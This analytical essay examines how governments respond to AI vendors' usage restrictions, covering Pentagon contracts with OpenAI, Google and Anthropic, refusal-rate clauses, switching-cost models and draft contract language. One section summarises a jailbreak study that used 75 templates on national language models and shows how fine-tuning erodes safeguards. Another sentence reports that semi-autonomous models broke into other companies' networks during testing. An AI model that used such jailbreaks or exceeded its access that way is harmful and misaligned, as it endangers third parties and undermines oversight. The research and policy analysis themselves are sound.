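The Irish broadcaster RTÉ wrote that ChatGPT and OpenAI's other products were also unavailable in China, and that this was "spurring the growth of homegrown AI models" from companies such as Alibaba and Baidu. Of the corporate evidence, this comes closest to supporting the critics' second link, and it fits the idea that buyers build their own models when no leading vendor will serve them. But RTÉ made the claim in passing and gave no evidence for it. Chinese technology companies also had a huge home market to supply and would probably have built models anyway, as Google and Meta did. Anthropic's rule can't have been the cause, because Alibaba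 and Baidu already had models when it took effect.

If the lack of American products did help Chinese developers, then by excluding one group of customers, vendors may have made it easier for all their other customers to leave. Cursor, for example, could build Composer 2 cheaply because Moonshot had published Kimi's parameters.

It would be more useful to know what ordinary Chinese-owned companies did after September 2025, especially subsidiaries in places like Singapore that had been using Claude and had no model of their own. They could have switched to another American vendor that still accepted them, bought a Chinese company's service, or run an open-weight model themselves.

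### Companies that leave because of refusals

None of these companies said that a model's refusals were why it built its own or switched. Companies in cybersecurity and biology are the most likely to do so for that reason. A company that tests its clients' defences has to write code that attacks those defences, and a vaccine developer may need to ask how a virus infects cells. Their legitimate requests can look much like the ones that vendors train models to refuse.

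The evidence that refusals push such companies to open-weight models is anecdotal. EdgeRunner AI measured high refusal rates on military questions, but those rates don't show whether customers left. An engineer's story about switching models after a refusal would also be weak evidence, since the employer may have kept its contract with the vendor and continued using the vendor's model for everything else.

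Fewer companies will probably abandon a vendor's models completely than complain about its restrictions. A well-known company may be able to do its work under the adjusted safeguards that Anthropic offers approved users. Open-weight models also lag in cyber capabilities, a serious drawback for a company that competes with attackers. A start-up that the vendor won't approve has more reason to leave.

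A partial move to in-house models is much more plausible than a complete one. A security company that sent only its refused requests to an open-weight model would have no reason to announce it, and its spending with the vendor might hardly change, so neither news reports nor sales figures would reveal the move. Better evidence would come from companies' logs of which requests they send to a second model and why, preferably from before and after a vendor tightened its filters. Interviews could help, but people remember refusals more easily than ordinary answers, so they may overestimate how often they were refused.

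### Why companies keep safeguards and ministries may not

A company that leaves a vendor to build its own model still has reasons to keep safeguards, one of which is liability. If its model leaks a client's data or helps someone commit a crime, the victims can sue, and the company no longer has a vendor to blame. The threat of a lawsuit is weaker when the harm is hard to trace to the model. A client whose files an AI agent deleted can prove the damage fairly easily, but the victim of a cyberattack would struggle to prove that a particular model made the attack possible.

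Customers also give these companies a reason to keep some safeguards. Cursor announced that it had earned a certificate for the security and reliability of its AI agents the day before it announced that its sale to SpaceX was complete. Businesses that let an agent change their code want some assurance that the agent won't ruin it. But customers mostly demand protection for themselves. A programmer who worries about leaked passwords may not care whether the same model would help a stranger write malware, and may even prefer a model that refuses less.

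Regulation can protect people who are not customers and cannot sue. For example, the European Union's AI Act imposes duties on companies that provide general-purpose models in Europe, including those that previously only bought access to other companies' models.

For the uses in dispute, a defence ministry faces little of the pressure from regulation, lawsuits and customers that companies face. The AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. In the United States, the Federal Tort Claims Act lets people sue the government for some harms its employees cause, but it excludes claims that arise from combat in wartime and many that arise from policy decisions. A ministry also has no customers to lose. It does have commanders who need the model to work, lawyers who advise on the law of war, and a legislature that can ask questions or withhold money.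 Their pressure favours a reliable model, but not necessarily one that refuses a lawful order or limits surveillance.

Companies that use a model only internally are somewhere in between. A trading firm that adapts an open-weight model for its own analysts has no customers who would ask to see a certificate, and outsiders may never learn that the model exists. The firm can still face lawsuits and inspections, but usually after the harm has occurred. If private companies do run models without safeguards, the practice is probably more common at firms like this than at Microsoft and Cursor, which sell their models to the public.

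## Where the safeguards are after the buyer leaves

A ministry that stops using a vendor's model loses whatever filters and monitoring the vendor ran, but its own regulations and its country's laws still apply. Critics who warn of a model with no safeguards are therefore exaggerating, at least about democracies. They could more plausibly argue that the remaining safeguards are weaker than the vendor's. The table shows who controls each safeguard under the buyer's six choices.

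| Buyer's choice | Trained refusals | Vendor monitoring | Contract terms | Buyer's own rules | Independent testing | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the restriction | Vendor | Vendor, if it runs the model | Vendor | Buyer | Outsiders can test the public version | Legislature and courts |
| Bargain or coerce | Vendor, perhaps at the buyer's request | Vendor, perhaps with looser settings | Both | Buyer | Outsiders can test the public version, but not a special one | Legislature and courts |
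| Switch vendor | New vendor | New vendor, if it runs the model | New vendor and buyer | Buyer | Outsiders can test the public version | Legislature and courts |
| Host a vendor's model | Vendor | Usually nobody | Both | Buyer | Buyer decides who tests its copy | Legislature and courts |
| Adapt an open-weight model | Buyer | Nobody | Developer's licence, which is hard to enforce | Buyer | Outsiders can test the original, but the buyer decides who tests its version | Legislature and courts |
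| Train its own model | Buyer | Nobody | None | Buyer | Buyer decides | Legislature and courts |

Vendor monitoring usually ends once the buyer hosts the vendor's model, even before the buyer has a model of its own. Anthropic had already lost it with Claude Gov. An in-house model also gives the buyer control over what the model is trained to refuse. The third link in the critics' argument therefore depends mostly on whether the buyer would remove those refusals and whether it would do its own monitoring. Outsiders would struggle to check either, because researchers can't test a model that a ministry keeps secret.

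### What OpenAI agreed to

The Pentagon's agreement with OpenAI shows that a vendor's limits can weaken when it writes them into a contract. OpenAI has three red lines: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. The contract language that OpenAI published is looser. It lets the department use the model for all lawful purposes, and bars the model from independently directing autonomous weapons only "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The clause therefore doesn't require human control where no other rule does.

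OpenAI replies that its model runs only in the cloud, whereas a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on board. This is a good answer for a drone that has lost its radio link, but a weaker one for software that chooses targets, because that software can run in a data centre. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the definition of an autonomous weapon should be updated to include such software. A language model can also help to direct weapons from a distance. *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026), a Brennan Center for Justice report, says that a successful entrant in a Pentagon drone-swarm contest plans to use an OpenAI model to turn spoken orders into instructions for machines.

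OpenAI also says that the contract refers to laws and policies "as they exist today", so the government can't loosen the limits by changing a rule. The published text only partly supports this. The testing requirement cites Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, by date. But the clause on human control refers to "Department policy" without a date, and the surveillance clause refers to "applicable" directives. Tillipman points out that the public can't assess how the freeze on laws and policies works without the full agreement.

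The surveillance clause changed within days. The first version covered only Americans' "private information", which would have left out the location records, browsing histories and financial data that brokers sell, according to Axios' *Scoop*. Dario Amodei had warned about these records, and Toh and Ayoub note that the Defense Intelligence Agency has bought smartphone location data. After a public backlash, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked Emil Michael to rework the clause. The new language prohibits deliberately tracking or monitoring Americans, including with purchased data. The department also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement.

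The amendment comes much closer to what Anthropic wanted, but Tillipman finds two weaknesses in it. It begins with the words "consistent with applicable laws", which leave the government to decide what those laws allow. It also prohibits surveillance only when the department "intentionally" uses the model for it. If an analyst asks for a map of a foreign smuggler's contacts and 40 of the people on it are Americans, the department could say it never intended to monitor them.

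OpenAI's safety stack may protect Americans better than these clauses. In *What Rights Do AI Companies Have in Government Contracts?*, Tillipman suggests that OpenAI's technical control could restrict the Pentagon more than the terms Anthropic sought. If a filter blocks a lawful request, the request probably stays blocked at first, because OpenAI runs the filter and the officer who typed the request can't turn it off.

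Over a longer period the department has the advantage. Hegseth's strategy calls for models without constraints that limit lawful military uses, and the department can switch vendors. Altman seems to accept this. Tillipman quotes him telling employees, "You do not get to make operational decisions". He hoped OpenAI's models would be good enough to keep the government as a customer "even if our safety stack annoys them". He also expected at least one rival, presumably xAI, to offer to do whatever the Pentagon wanted.

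OpenAI's contract may contain more about who prevails. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) reports that the February 27 version has a section called "System Oversight", which the government redacted completely. None of the documents the news site obtained about Google or xAI has such a section. But the government had not yet released those companies' agreements for classified networks, so the section's absence from these documents doesn't show that OpenAI got better terms.

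### The clause on "minimal refusal rates"

The Pentagon also wanted a model that seldom refuses. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* describes another document from the same lawsuit, an updated contract labelled P00003. OpenAI's duties in the contract include testing and refining "OpenAI Mission Models", defined as models for national security work with "minimal refusal rates". A separate document, which OpenAI and the government signed on February 6, indicates that OpenAI accepted an expanded contract with the same label.

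OpenAI denies ever agreeing to this language. Its spokesperson said the document appeared to be a draft from the department, that OpenAI rejected the phrase, and that the department agreed to remove it. A Pentagon spokesperson said the phrase appears in no active contract with OpenAI.

The government's lawyer was less consistent. The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and nothing it received was marked "draft". When it asked whether the document with the clause was final, the Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon said it was the signed version. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer said to disregard that answer. Days later, the lawyer said the document was not the final version and promised to send the correct one, without giving a date. The February 27 contract has a section with the same heading, but the government redacted its text.

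This may be an honest mistake, since agencies do release the wrong files. Or OpenAI may have signed the clause on February 6 and removed it three weeks later. By OpenAI's own account, though, the department asked for such a model. That request matters more for the critics' argument than whether OpenAI agreed, because it shows that a buyer who wants fewer refusals can start by asking its vendor for them.

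Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told The Intercept that the phrase probably means "little or no safeguards". That may go too far, since a model that very rarely refuses can still have filters and logs around it, and Army veterans have found that ordinary models refuse many questions soldiers commonly ask. But the paperwork doesn't specify which requests the department had in mind, so the clause could cover both explaining how to clear a minefield and helping with an unlawful strike.

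### Google's terms and the pressure on vendors

From what is public, Google conceded more than OpenAI. Google agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal*, which cites The Information. Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* reports that the agreement also denies Google "any right to control or veto lawful government operational decision-making". Google gives the department access through an API, which lets the department's software send requests to the model. Google may therefore still run some of the filters, but the government has a large say in how strict they are.

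In a post that Axios quotes, Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, dismissed the contract's wording on domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons as "aspirational language with no legal restrictions". Google says it remains committed to both limits.

Other vendors may have weakened their safeguards too. OpenAI wrote in February that other labs had reduced or removed their guardrails in national security work and relied mainly on usage policies. OpenAI was defending its own deal, but the description fits Claude Gov.

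Government policy now pushes vendors further in this direction. The president's June memorandum directs agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit the government's use of their technology, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*. The memorandum also requires that no company be able to disable a system the military depends on, so OpenAI might have to ask whether a stricter filter counts as disabling part of one. Tillipman describes a draft clause for civilian agencies that would prohibit a model from refusing to produce data or analysis because of its vendor's policies.

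This pressure makes the third link less important. If a vendor will supply a model that seldom refuses and let the government choose the filter settings, the government would lose few vendor safeguards by switching to an in-house model.

### Jailbreak tests on national models

The best evidence on how safe national models are comes from researchers at Seoul National University. *Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign LLMs* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2025) evaluates ten models, including their knowledge of six countries. Eight are what the researchers call sovereign models, which domestic institutions developed with local data as national alternatives to the dominant models. The other two, Meta's Llama 3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o, served as American baselines.

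For the safety test, the researchers wrote ten harmful requests, two on each of five topics: crime, abuse, hate speech, self-harm and sensitive history. One was for instructions to build a remotely detonated device. They put each request to the models plainly, then disguised it with 75 jailbreak templates from a tool called GPTFuzzer, for a total of 750 disguised requests per model. The table gives the share that led to a harmful answer. It leaves out GPT-4o and the Korean model HyperClovaX, for which they reported no jailbreak results, and includes a larger Llama model added for this test.

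| Model | Developer | Harmful answers to 10 plain requests | Harmful answers to disguised requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | Meta, United States | 1 | 14.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | Meta, United States | 0 | 15.6% |
| Qwen2 7B | Alibaba, China | 0 | 32.3% |
| Typhoon 8B | SCBX, Thailand | 1 | 34.0% |
| Exaone 3 7.8B | LG, South Korea | 1 | 36.5% |
| Mistral 123B | Mistral, France | 2 | 56.8% |
| Qwen2 72B | Alibaba, China | 0 | 61.5% |
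| Nordic Llama 8B | AI Sweden | 5 | 70.8% |
| Ministral 8B | Mistral, France | 2 | 73.6% |

Other developers adapted two of the models from Llama 3 8B, and both gave harmful answers more often than the original. Typhoon did so more than twice as often, and Nordic Llama about four and a half times as often. These results support earlier research, cited by Chae and colleagues, showing that further training can weaken a model's defences. A government that adapts an open-weight model can lose some of the model's safeguards without deciding to remove them.

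The test has serious limits. It used one method of attack and only ten underlying requests, so the 750 results for each model are far from independent. A single request that a model handles badly could account for 10 percentage points of its score. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and Meta's are the only American ones in the table, so the test can't show whether other American models would also have done better. The test also left out the filters that a government might put around the models, and none of the requests concerned military work.

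### Neglect, lack of skill or intent

Chae and colleagues suggest that national developers concentrate on language and culture and underestimate the importance of safety. The researchers found no documented safety measures for Typhoon or Nordic Llama. They report no evidence that the Thai or Swedish developers wanted models that would answer dangerous requests, such as how to build a bomb.

Lack of skill seems a good explanation for Nordic Llama's weakened defences. Its developers adapted Llama 3 for Nordic languages, but the adapted model answered 61.4% of the questions about Norway correctly, compared with 62.4% for the original. Nobody would have chosen to weaken the model's defences without improving the knowledge the adaptation was supposed to add.

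A company's funding explains less. Alibaba is one of the largest technology companies, yet its larger model gave harmful answers nearly twice as often as its smaller one. Mistral is also well funded, and both its models did badly. These companies could probably have made their models harder to jailbreak, so they must have had other priorities.

Missing safeguards are easier to correct when they result from neglect or lack of skill than when they result from intent. A developer that neglected safety may welcome better tools and advice, but an offer of help will not persuade a ministry that removed refusals on purpose to restore them. The Pentagon's draft clause shows intent, at least about refusals. The national models mostly show neglect, and their developers were making general-purpose products for the public.

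Adaptation can also leave a buyer with a model that refuses the wrong requests. EdgeRunner AI's adapted model still refused nearly all of the veterans' plain questions. Typhoon refused nine of the ten plain harmful requests but answered a third of the disguised ones. An in-house model could have both faults, refusing soldiers' legitimate questions while answering harmful requests from anyone who knows a jailbreak.

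### A state's own rules

States had rules about weapons long before AI vendors had usage policies. The Department of Defense's *Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version, is meant to reduce the probability and consequences of failures in autonomous weapons. It applies whether the software comes from a vendor or the military itself.

The directive doesn't ban autonomous weapons, but according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), it requires officials to test them, train the people who use them and give them controls that trained operators can readily understand. Some systems also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before the military fields them. The primer lists the under secretary for research and engineering among those who must approve development. Emil Michael, who holds that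 post, negotiated against Anthropic's restriction on such weapons. The deputy secretary can waive the senior review for an urgent military need.

Congress also requires the department to notify the congressional defence committees within 30 days of granting a waiver, explain why it did so, describe the weapon and state how long the waiver will last, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory. Anthropic has no comparable duty when it relaxes its usage policy for a government customer. Voters can also remove a government, and courts can hear claims that it broke the law. Khlaaf criticises the Pentagon's approach but also objects to letting private companies decide matters in warfare that are "ultimately state obligations".

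This is a strong argument against treating vendors as the natural guardians of safety, but only if the state's rules have some effect. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that the department had not required any weapon to undergo the senior review. Perhaps no proposed weapon was both autonomous and lethal enough to need it, or officials had waived it. The department still discloses little about how it applies the directive, as DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) notes.

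The rules are also changing. The June memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and requires annual reviews to keep up with AI. In a letter to Hegseth, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) raised concerns about a rapid revision and asked how the department would manage the risks if it shortened testing or left commanders less room for human judgement. A revision could also tighten the rules, for instance by covering the targeting software that CSIS is worried about. But the memorandum's main purpose is to speed up the adoption of AI, so a looser directive is more likely.

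The same memorandum bars agencies from using AI for unlawful surveillance and holds commanders accountable for following privacy rules, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*. These rules would also apply to an in-house model, but they don't address Amodei's complaint that the law permitted too much.

### When public provision protects quality

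*The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) offers a theory of when a government should do a job itself because a contract can't specify quality. Its main example is prisons. A contract can fix the number of guards and the size of the cells, but it can't specify everything about how guards should treat prisoners. A private operator that hires cheaper, less experienced guards keeps the savings, while the prisoners bear much of the harm. A public manager needs the government's permission to make the same cut and gains little from it.

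The private operator also has a stronger incentive to improve the service, because it can bargain for a share of an improvement's value. A public employee gets a smaller share, because the government can replace them and still use their idea. Public provision is therefore better when hidden cost-cutting would do great harm and innovation matters little, while private provision is better when innovation matters a lot or when contracts or competition can prevent the harmful cuts.

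An example with invented figures shows how this could apply to a military model. Skipping some safety tests would save $20 million but cause mistakes that cost the agency $30 million, and the contract can't describe the tests precisely enough to require them. Building a better monitor would take $10 million of effort and be worth $30 million.

A vendor on a fixed fee skips the tests and keeps the 20 it saves, though the resulting mistakes cost 30. It also builds the monitor, which costs 10 and is worth 30, because it expects to receive half of that value, or 15. The total gain is 20 − 30 + 30 − 10 = 10. A government team must ask permission to skip the tests, and the agency refuses because it would lose more than it saved. But if the team expects only a quarter of the monitor's value, or 7.5, it doesn't build the monitor, so the total gain is zero. The vendor does slightly better here despite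 skipping the tests, but the government team would do better if the mistakes cost more than 40.

Mistakes by a targeting system can kill people, which favours the government team, but AI also improves very quickly, and that favours the vendor. The theory doesn't settle which is better, but it does show that public provision depends on whether the official who can refuse permission cares about quality. If the agency decides to skip the tests, its team saves 20, causes 30 in harm and builds no monitor, for a result of −10, which is worse than with the vendor.

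The Pentagon has made cuts of roughly this kind. Toh and Ayoub write that it has "sharply curtailed" its department-wide efforts to test major weapons systems and assess the risk of civilian harm, and The Intercept has reported that it slashed its civilian-protection staff. The Brennan Center campaigns for civil liberties and criticises much of the department's AI policy. Neither publication has shown that the cuts caused a particular failure, but the argument for trusting the state's own safeguards relies on these testers and analysts. In 2012 Pentagon testers found that the Army's DCGS-A software didn't work properly, and the Army fixed serious security faults as a result. An in-house language model would need people who can find such problems.

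A vendor's safety team isn't permanent either, since the company can shrink it without asking anyone. A later administration could restore the testing jobs, and Congress could require it to. But new testers would need time to learn the work, and the military is adopting AI now.

The theory also assumes that the buyer wants the quality that the supplier is tempted to cut. In the dispute over Claude, the supplier wanted to keep restrictions that the buyer wanted removed. Public provision doesn't protect a safeguard that the government considers a defect.

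### Misuse and the model's own mistakes

Some safeguards are meant to stop people from misusing a model, while others protect people from the model's errors or from misaligned behaviour, in which the model pursues something its users don't want. A ministry may resent a filter that stops it from analysing Americans' location records, but it doesn't want to bomb the wrong building because the model misread an image. The White House asks for systems that are "robust, steerable, controllable" in its *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the June memorandum.

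A ministry also wants some protection against misuse by its own staff, such as an analyst who looks up a former spouse. The Air Force's NIPRGPT logged every exchange, though no vendor's usage policy required it to. An in-house model is therefore likely to have logs and access controls even if its owner has removed the refusals. But it may not protect outsiders from the ministry itself.

A buyer that wants a reliable model may not be able to produce one. The contracts that The Intercept obtained show that the Pentagon expected help from all four of its vendors. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI agreed to run exercises that forecast the risks of their upcoming models, so that the department could "avoid strategic surprise". OpenAI also promised to keep safety and alignment researchers with security clearances involved in its classified work. Such researchers are scarce, and a buyer that leaves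 its vendors has to hire them itself or do without them.

Khlaaf doubts that the labs are much good at this. She told The Intercept that they give little evidence for their risk forecasts and focus on dangers that suit them. She also noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had recently disclosed that semi-autonomous models broke into other companies' computer networks during testing. If she is right, a buyer loses less by leaving than the contracts suggest. But the same incidents show that even the richest developers can't fully control their models, and a small government team would probably find it harder.

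Such a team would probably have a weaker model, which limits some of the dangers. A model with weaker cyber skills than the leading models is less likely to break into a network by accident. But it may also make ordinary mistakes more often, such as misreading a report or inventing a source, and those can be just as deadly in a targeting office.

Outsiders can't easily judge whether the department can catch these mistakes. Jack Shanahan, who ran the Pentagon's first joint AI centre, told DefenseScoop that officials should have said more plainly that they work with the four companies to understand how the companies test their models. He thinks the military can discuss testing without revealing anything sensitive. If the department built a model in-house, it would have no vendor test results to compare with its own, and the model's builders and testers might work for the same officials.

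## Writing restrictions that a powerful buyer will accept

In the worked example of the net-value formula, the buyer lost $20 million a year to blocked uses and expected to lose $100 million a year to a possible cut-off. A vendor can therefore do more to keep such a customer by changing what happens in a disagreement than by changing what it forbids. Buyers and legislators can also make a restriction easier to accept, and each option changes a particular term of the formula.

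### What vendors can offer

Narrowing a ban lowers b, the share of value that restrictions block. A ban on "surveillance", read literally, stops an analyst from watching an enemy airfield by satellite, even though few people at an AI company would object to that use. A short list of exclusions gives officials less to ask permission for. But the more precisely a vendor describes a forbidden use, the easier it is to find a similar use that the wording doesn't cover. The word "intentionally" in OpenAI's surveillance clause may allow this. A vendor that can't see how the buyer uses its model might learn of such a use only from a leak. An exclusion that is too broad is easier to detect, because officials keep requesting exceptions.

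An exclusion that merely repeats the law still has some value. Tillipman points out in Washington Technology that it can change the remedies, since the vendor can treat a violation as a breach of its contract.

A long notice period lowers D, the loss from a cut-off, because the buyer has time to move. A promise to keep serving the buyer during a dispute lowers q, the chance of a cut-off. A vendor that never meant to leave suddenly gives up little by offering either. In ordinary defence contracts they may add little, because the contractor must usually keep working during a dispute anyway. But the Pentagon's 2025 deals with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI were "other transactions", which are exempt from the usual procurement rules. Their terms depend on what the two sides negotiate, so a written promise could matter a good deal. If the buyer keeps paying for backups it wouldn't otherwise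 need, it doesn't believe the promise.

The vendor also has to choose between technical and contractual limits. A filter can stop a forbidden use, but it also blocks some legitimate requests, which raises b. A vendor that can update the filter can also interrupt the buyer's work, which raises q. A contractual limit avoids both problems but is much harder to enforce.

NSPM-11, the president's June 2026 memorandum on AI in national security, favours contractual limits. Under the White House's rule, no company may be able to disable or degrade a system the military depends on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. A vendor can do these things through a filter it controls, but not through a contract term. On a literal reading, Anthropic's arrangement for Claude Gov already met most of this requirement, because the company couldn't alter or shut down a model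 after delivery.

A possible compromise is for the buyer to run the vendor's filter on its own network and change it only with the vendor's agreement. The buyer could quietly loosen the settings, so the arrangement needs a log that someone outside the buyer's chain of command reads.

### A broad ban rewritten

Suppose the contract in the worked example contains this sentence:

> The customer may not use the model for surveillance or weapons.

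The vendor offers to replace it:

> The customer may not use the model to compile profiles of people in the United States in bulk without a warrant, or to let a weapon choose and attack people without a person's approval. If the parties disagree about whether this covers a particular use, the customer's reading stands until an arbitrator with a security clearance decides. The vendor will give 12 months' notice before ending service for any reason, and until then will leave the delivered version running unchanged.

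Assume that the narrower wording cuts the blocked share of value from 2% to 0.5%, and that a year's notice halves the loss from a cut-off, from 500 to 250. The yearly chance of a cut-off stays at 20%, and the other inputs are unchanged. Amounts are in millions of dollars a year.

| Contract | b | D | Value of staying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad ban, no promise | 0.02 | 500 | 780 |
| Narrow exclusion only | 0.005 | 500 | 795 |
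| Broad ban with the promise | 0.02 | 250 | 830 |
| Narrow exclusion with the promise | 0.005 | 250 | 845 |

Switching to the rival vendor is worth 795, so the buyer would leave under the original contract and stay under the new one. The promise adds 50 to the value of staying, and the narrower wording adds only 15. If the buyer disregards the promise, staying and switching are worth the same. If the rival offered the same year's notice, the value of switching would rise to only about 803, because the buyer already has little fear that the rival will cut it off.

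An open-weight model is worth 620, so moving entirely in-house was never attractive. The new contract matters more for a buyer that would keep the vendor and run a small in-house model for the forbidden uses. Under the old contract, the small model was worth up to 65 a year (15 for the uses it recovered and 50 as a backup). Under the new one, it is worth about 29, because it recovers less and the buyer has less need of a backup. Some buyers would no longer find it worth the cost.

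Under this wording, the vendor risks having to serve a customer for a year after that customer has broken the exclusion, and the customer's reading of the clause prevails in the meantime. A vendor that considers even one forbidden strike intolerable shouldn't sign it. But the clause means an officer wouldn't have to call a company for permission during an operation, the prospect that seems to have alarmed the Pentagon most in its talks with Anthropic.

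### What buyers can do for themselves

A buyer with several suppliers is less likely to be left with none, though it pays for more licences and security approvals. Wei and Shu propose testing whether a military system's mission could continue if one supplier changed its policy, withdrew its service or failed certification. The buyer could run this test as a drill, turning off one supplier at a time for a day. If work stops, the remaining suppliers could not replace the missing one, perhaps because they all depended on the same cloud or contractor's platform.

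Replaceable models lower S, the one-time cost of moving. Wei and Shu propose converting every model's output into a common format before other software uses it, so that the software doesn't depend on one vendor's model. They also propose a reduced mode of operation for when no approved model is available. They report no experiments, and the design is a public version of a proprietary framework that they promote, so nobody can yet tell how much switching would cost under it. A common format also can't preserve a feature that only one model has. Officials would discover this when they tried to move and found that some staff relied on such a feature.

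Version control lets the buyer keep a fixed version of a model until it chooses to change (known as pinning), and return to the old version if the new one performs badly. A vendor's update therefore can't suddenly make the model refuse a familiar task. But g, the capability shortfall, grows as public models improve and the pinned one stays the same. The Pentagon wants new models within 30 days of their release, so it would have to test them very quickly or accept more surprises. If a buyer's staff get better answers from public models at home, it has probably pinned its version for too long.

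The right to test helps a buyer estimate b before it depends on a model. Refusal rates vary so much between models and question sets that an agency learns little from a vendor's published figures. It needs to test the model on its own tasks and repeat the tests after each update. Testing fails if the questions don't resemble real work, which would show up as users reporting refusals that never occurred in the tests.

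Intellectual-property rights determine who may repair and upgrade a system. In August 2025 the Pentagon published guidance on these rights for AI, as a supplement to its general guidebook. According to Trope, in *When Deft Hands Are Needed*, the department wants licences that let it use, maintain, repair and upgrade an AI system throughout its life, with or without the original developer. It had learned from experience with aircraft. The rights it usually bought covered operating, installing and maintaining equipment and training people to use it, but not upgrading it, so the manufacturer could keep that work for itself. In 2006 the Government Accountability Office named the C-17, F-22 and C-130J among the aircraft for which a lack of technical data rights had limited the services' plans.

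Upgrade rights would lower S and slow the growth of g after a vendor left. But upgrading a language model requires people who can train it and access to its parameters, which are the vendor's most valuable asset. A vendor will charge a lot for upgrade rights or refuse to sell them. The rights have failed if the buyer holds them for years and still asks the vendor to do every upgrade.

Trope argues that the department's threats against Anthropic turned a coherent strategy into a conflicted one. That seems right, because a developer will be slower to license its parameters to a buyer that may later use threats to get terms the developer had refused.

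### The civilian clause

Civilian agencies nearly got "any lawful use" as a standard contract term. In March 2026 the General Services Administration published a draft clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, that would have given the government an irrevocable licence to use an AI system for "any lawful Government purpose" during the contract. The clause would also have banned refusals based on the vendor's discretionary policies, but it didn't require the vendor to retrain the model or alter its parameters.

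Under the draft, a vendor would therefore have had to switch off its filters but could have kept refusals trained into the model. This would have encouraged vendors to move their limits from written policies, which they can renegotiate, into the model, where limits are slow to change and hard to predict. The draft was less strict than it looked, because an agency and a vendor could agree to revise the licence for a particular order.

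After industry objected, the agency dropped the "any lawful" licence in June. According to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), the new draft limited the government to the purposes in its contract and to the product's commercially available features. The final version took effect on October 19 and overrides any conflicting vendor terms, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the final version made many changes but did not bring back the licence.

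Under the final clause, the government may test a model for bias, truthfulness and safety, and may suspend its use at any time. The vendor must tell the government within seven days about any material change that weakens safety guardrails, increases bias or worsens the answers. Civilian buyers evidently consider the loss of some safeguards a defect, which is evidence against the assumption that governments always want fewer of them. But a week's notice hardly lowers D, because no agency can move to another model that fast. A more useful provision in the March draft called for access to a replacement model for at least 30 days before the old one disappeared, but it required only "reasonable effort".

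The government could also use its testing right to put political pressure on vendors, because it is allowed to test for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, said in *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026) that she didn't know exactly what the phrase meant. Her worry would be confirmed if agencies kept suspending models without explaining which test the models had failed.

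### Enforcing the June memorandum

NSPM-11 is tougher on vendors than the civilian clause. It requires defence and intelligence agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that show a repeated pattern of conduct inconsistent with the memorandum's policies, even where the company is only a subcontractor. Agency heads may grant exceptions of up to a year, for example for urgent operations or testing, and must report each exception to two of the president's advisers within 30 days. The memorandum also gave agencies 120 days to revise their purchasing so that they can quickly adopt the most advanced models from several vendors.

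Buying from several vendors and forbidding remote shutdowns should both lower q. The threat of termination is meant to lower b by making restrictions expensive for vendors, but it could also raise g if the company with the best model would rather lose the contract than drop its restrictions. A growing number of exceptions would be the clearest sign of that. The reported use of Anthropic's Mythos at the National Security Agency suggests how such exceptions might arise.

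The memorandum is unclear about whether a vendor shows such a "pattern" if it has two exclusions and states both before signing. Its rule concerns a company's ability to stop or alter a system, which a purely contractual exclusion does not provide. An administration that dislikes the vendor could still read the rule more broadly. Crowell & Moring expects the memorandum's principles to become contract requirements, which may resolve this.

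The memorandum offers little protection to anyone else. It requires agencies to respect civil liberties but creates no right that a person could enforce in court. The privacy group EPIC calls that requirement "lip service" in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). A later president could also replace the memorandum, just as it replaced the previous one.

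### Laws that a buyer can't escape by switching

A statute can apply the same limit to every supplier and to the government's own models. If Congress required a warrant before an agency could buy Americans' location records, the National Security Agency would need one whether it analysed them with Claude, Grok or its own model.

In the formula, such a law makes b the same for every choice. Suppose the law forbids exactly what the vendor's original restriction blocked, which was 2% of the value. Staying is still worth 780, but switching falls from 795 to 776 and the open-weight model falls from 620 to 605. The buyer no longer gains by looking for a more permissive vendor. The buyer and vendor also have less to disagree about, because the vendor doesn't have to insist on the limit itself.

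Laws fail in other ways. Congress may allow so many waivers that the limit rarely applies, or an agency may interpret the limit in secret. Regular counts of waivers and reports from inspectors general would reveal some of this. A national law also doesn't bind a foreign government that downloads an open-weight model.

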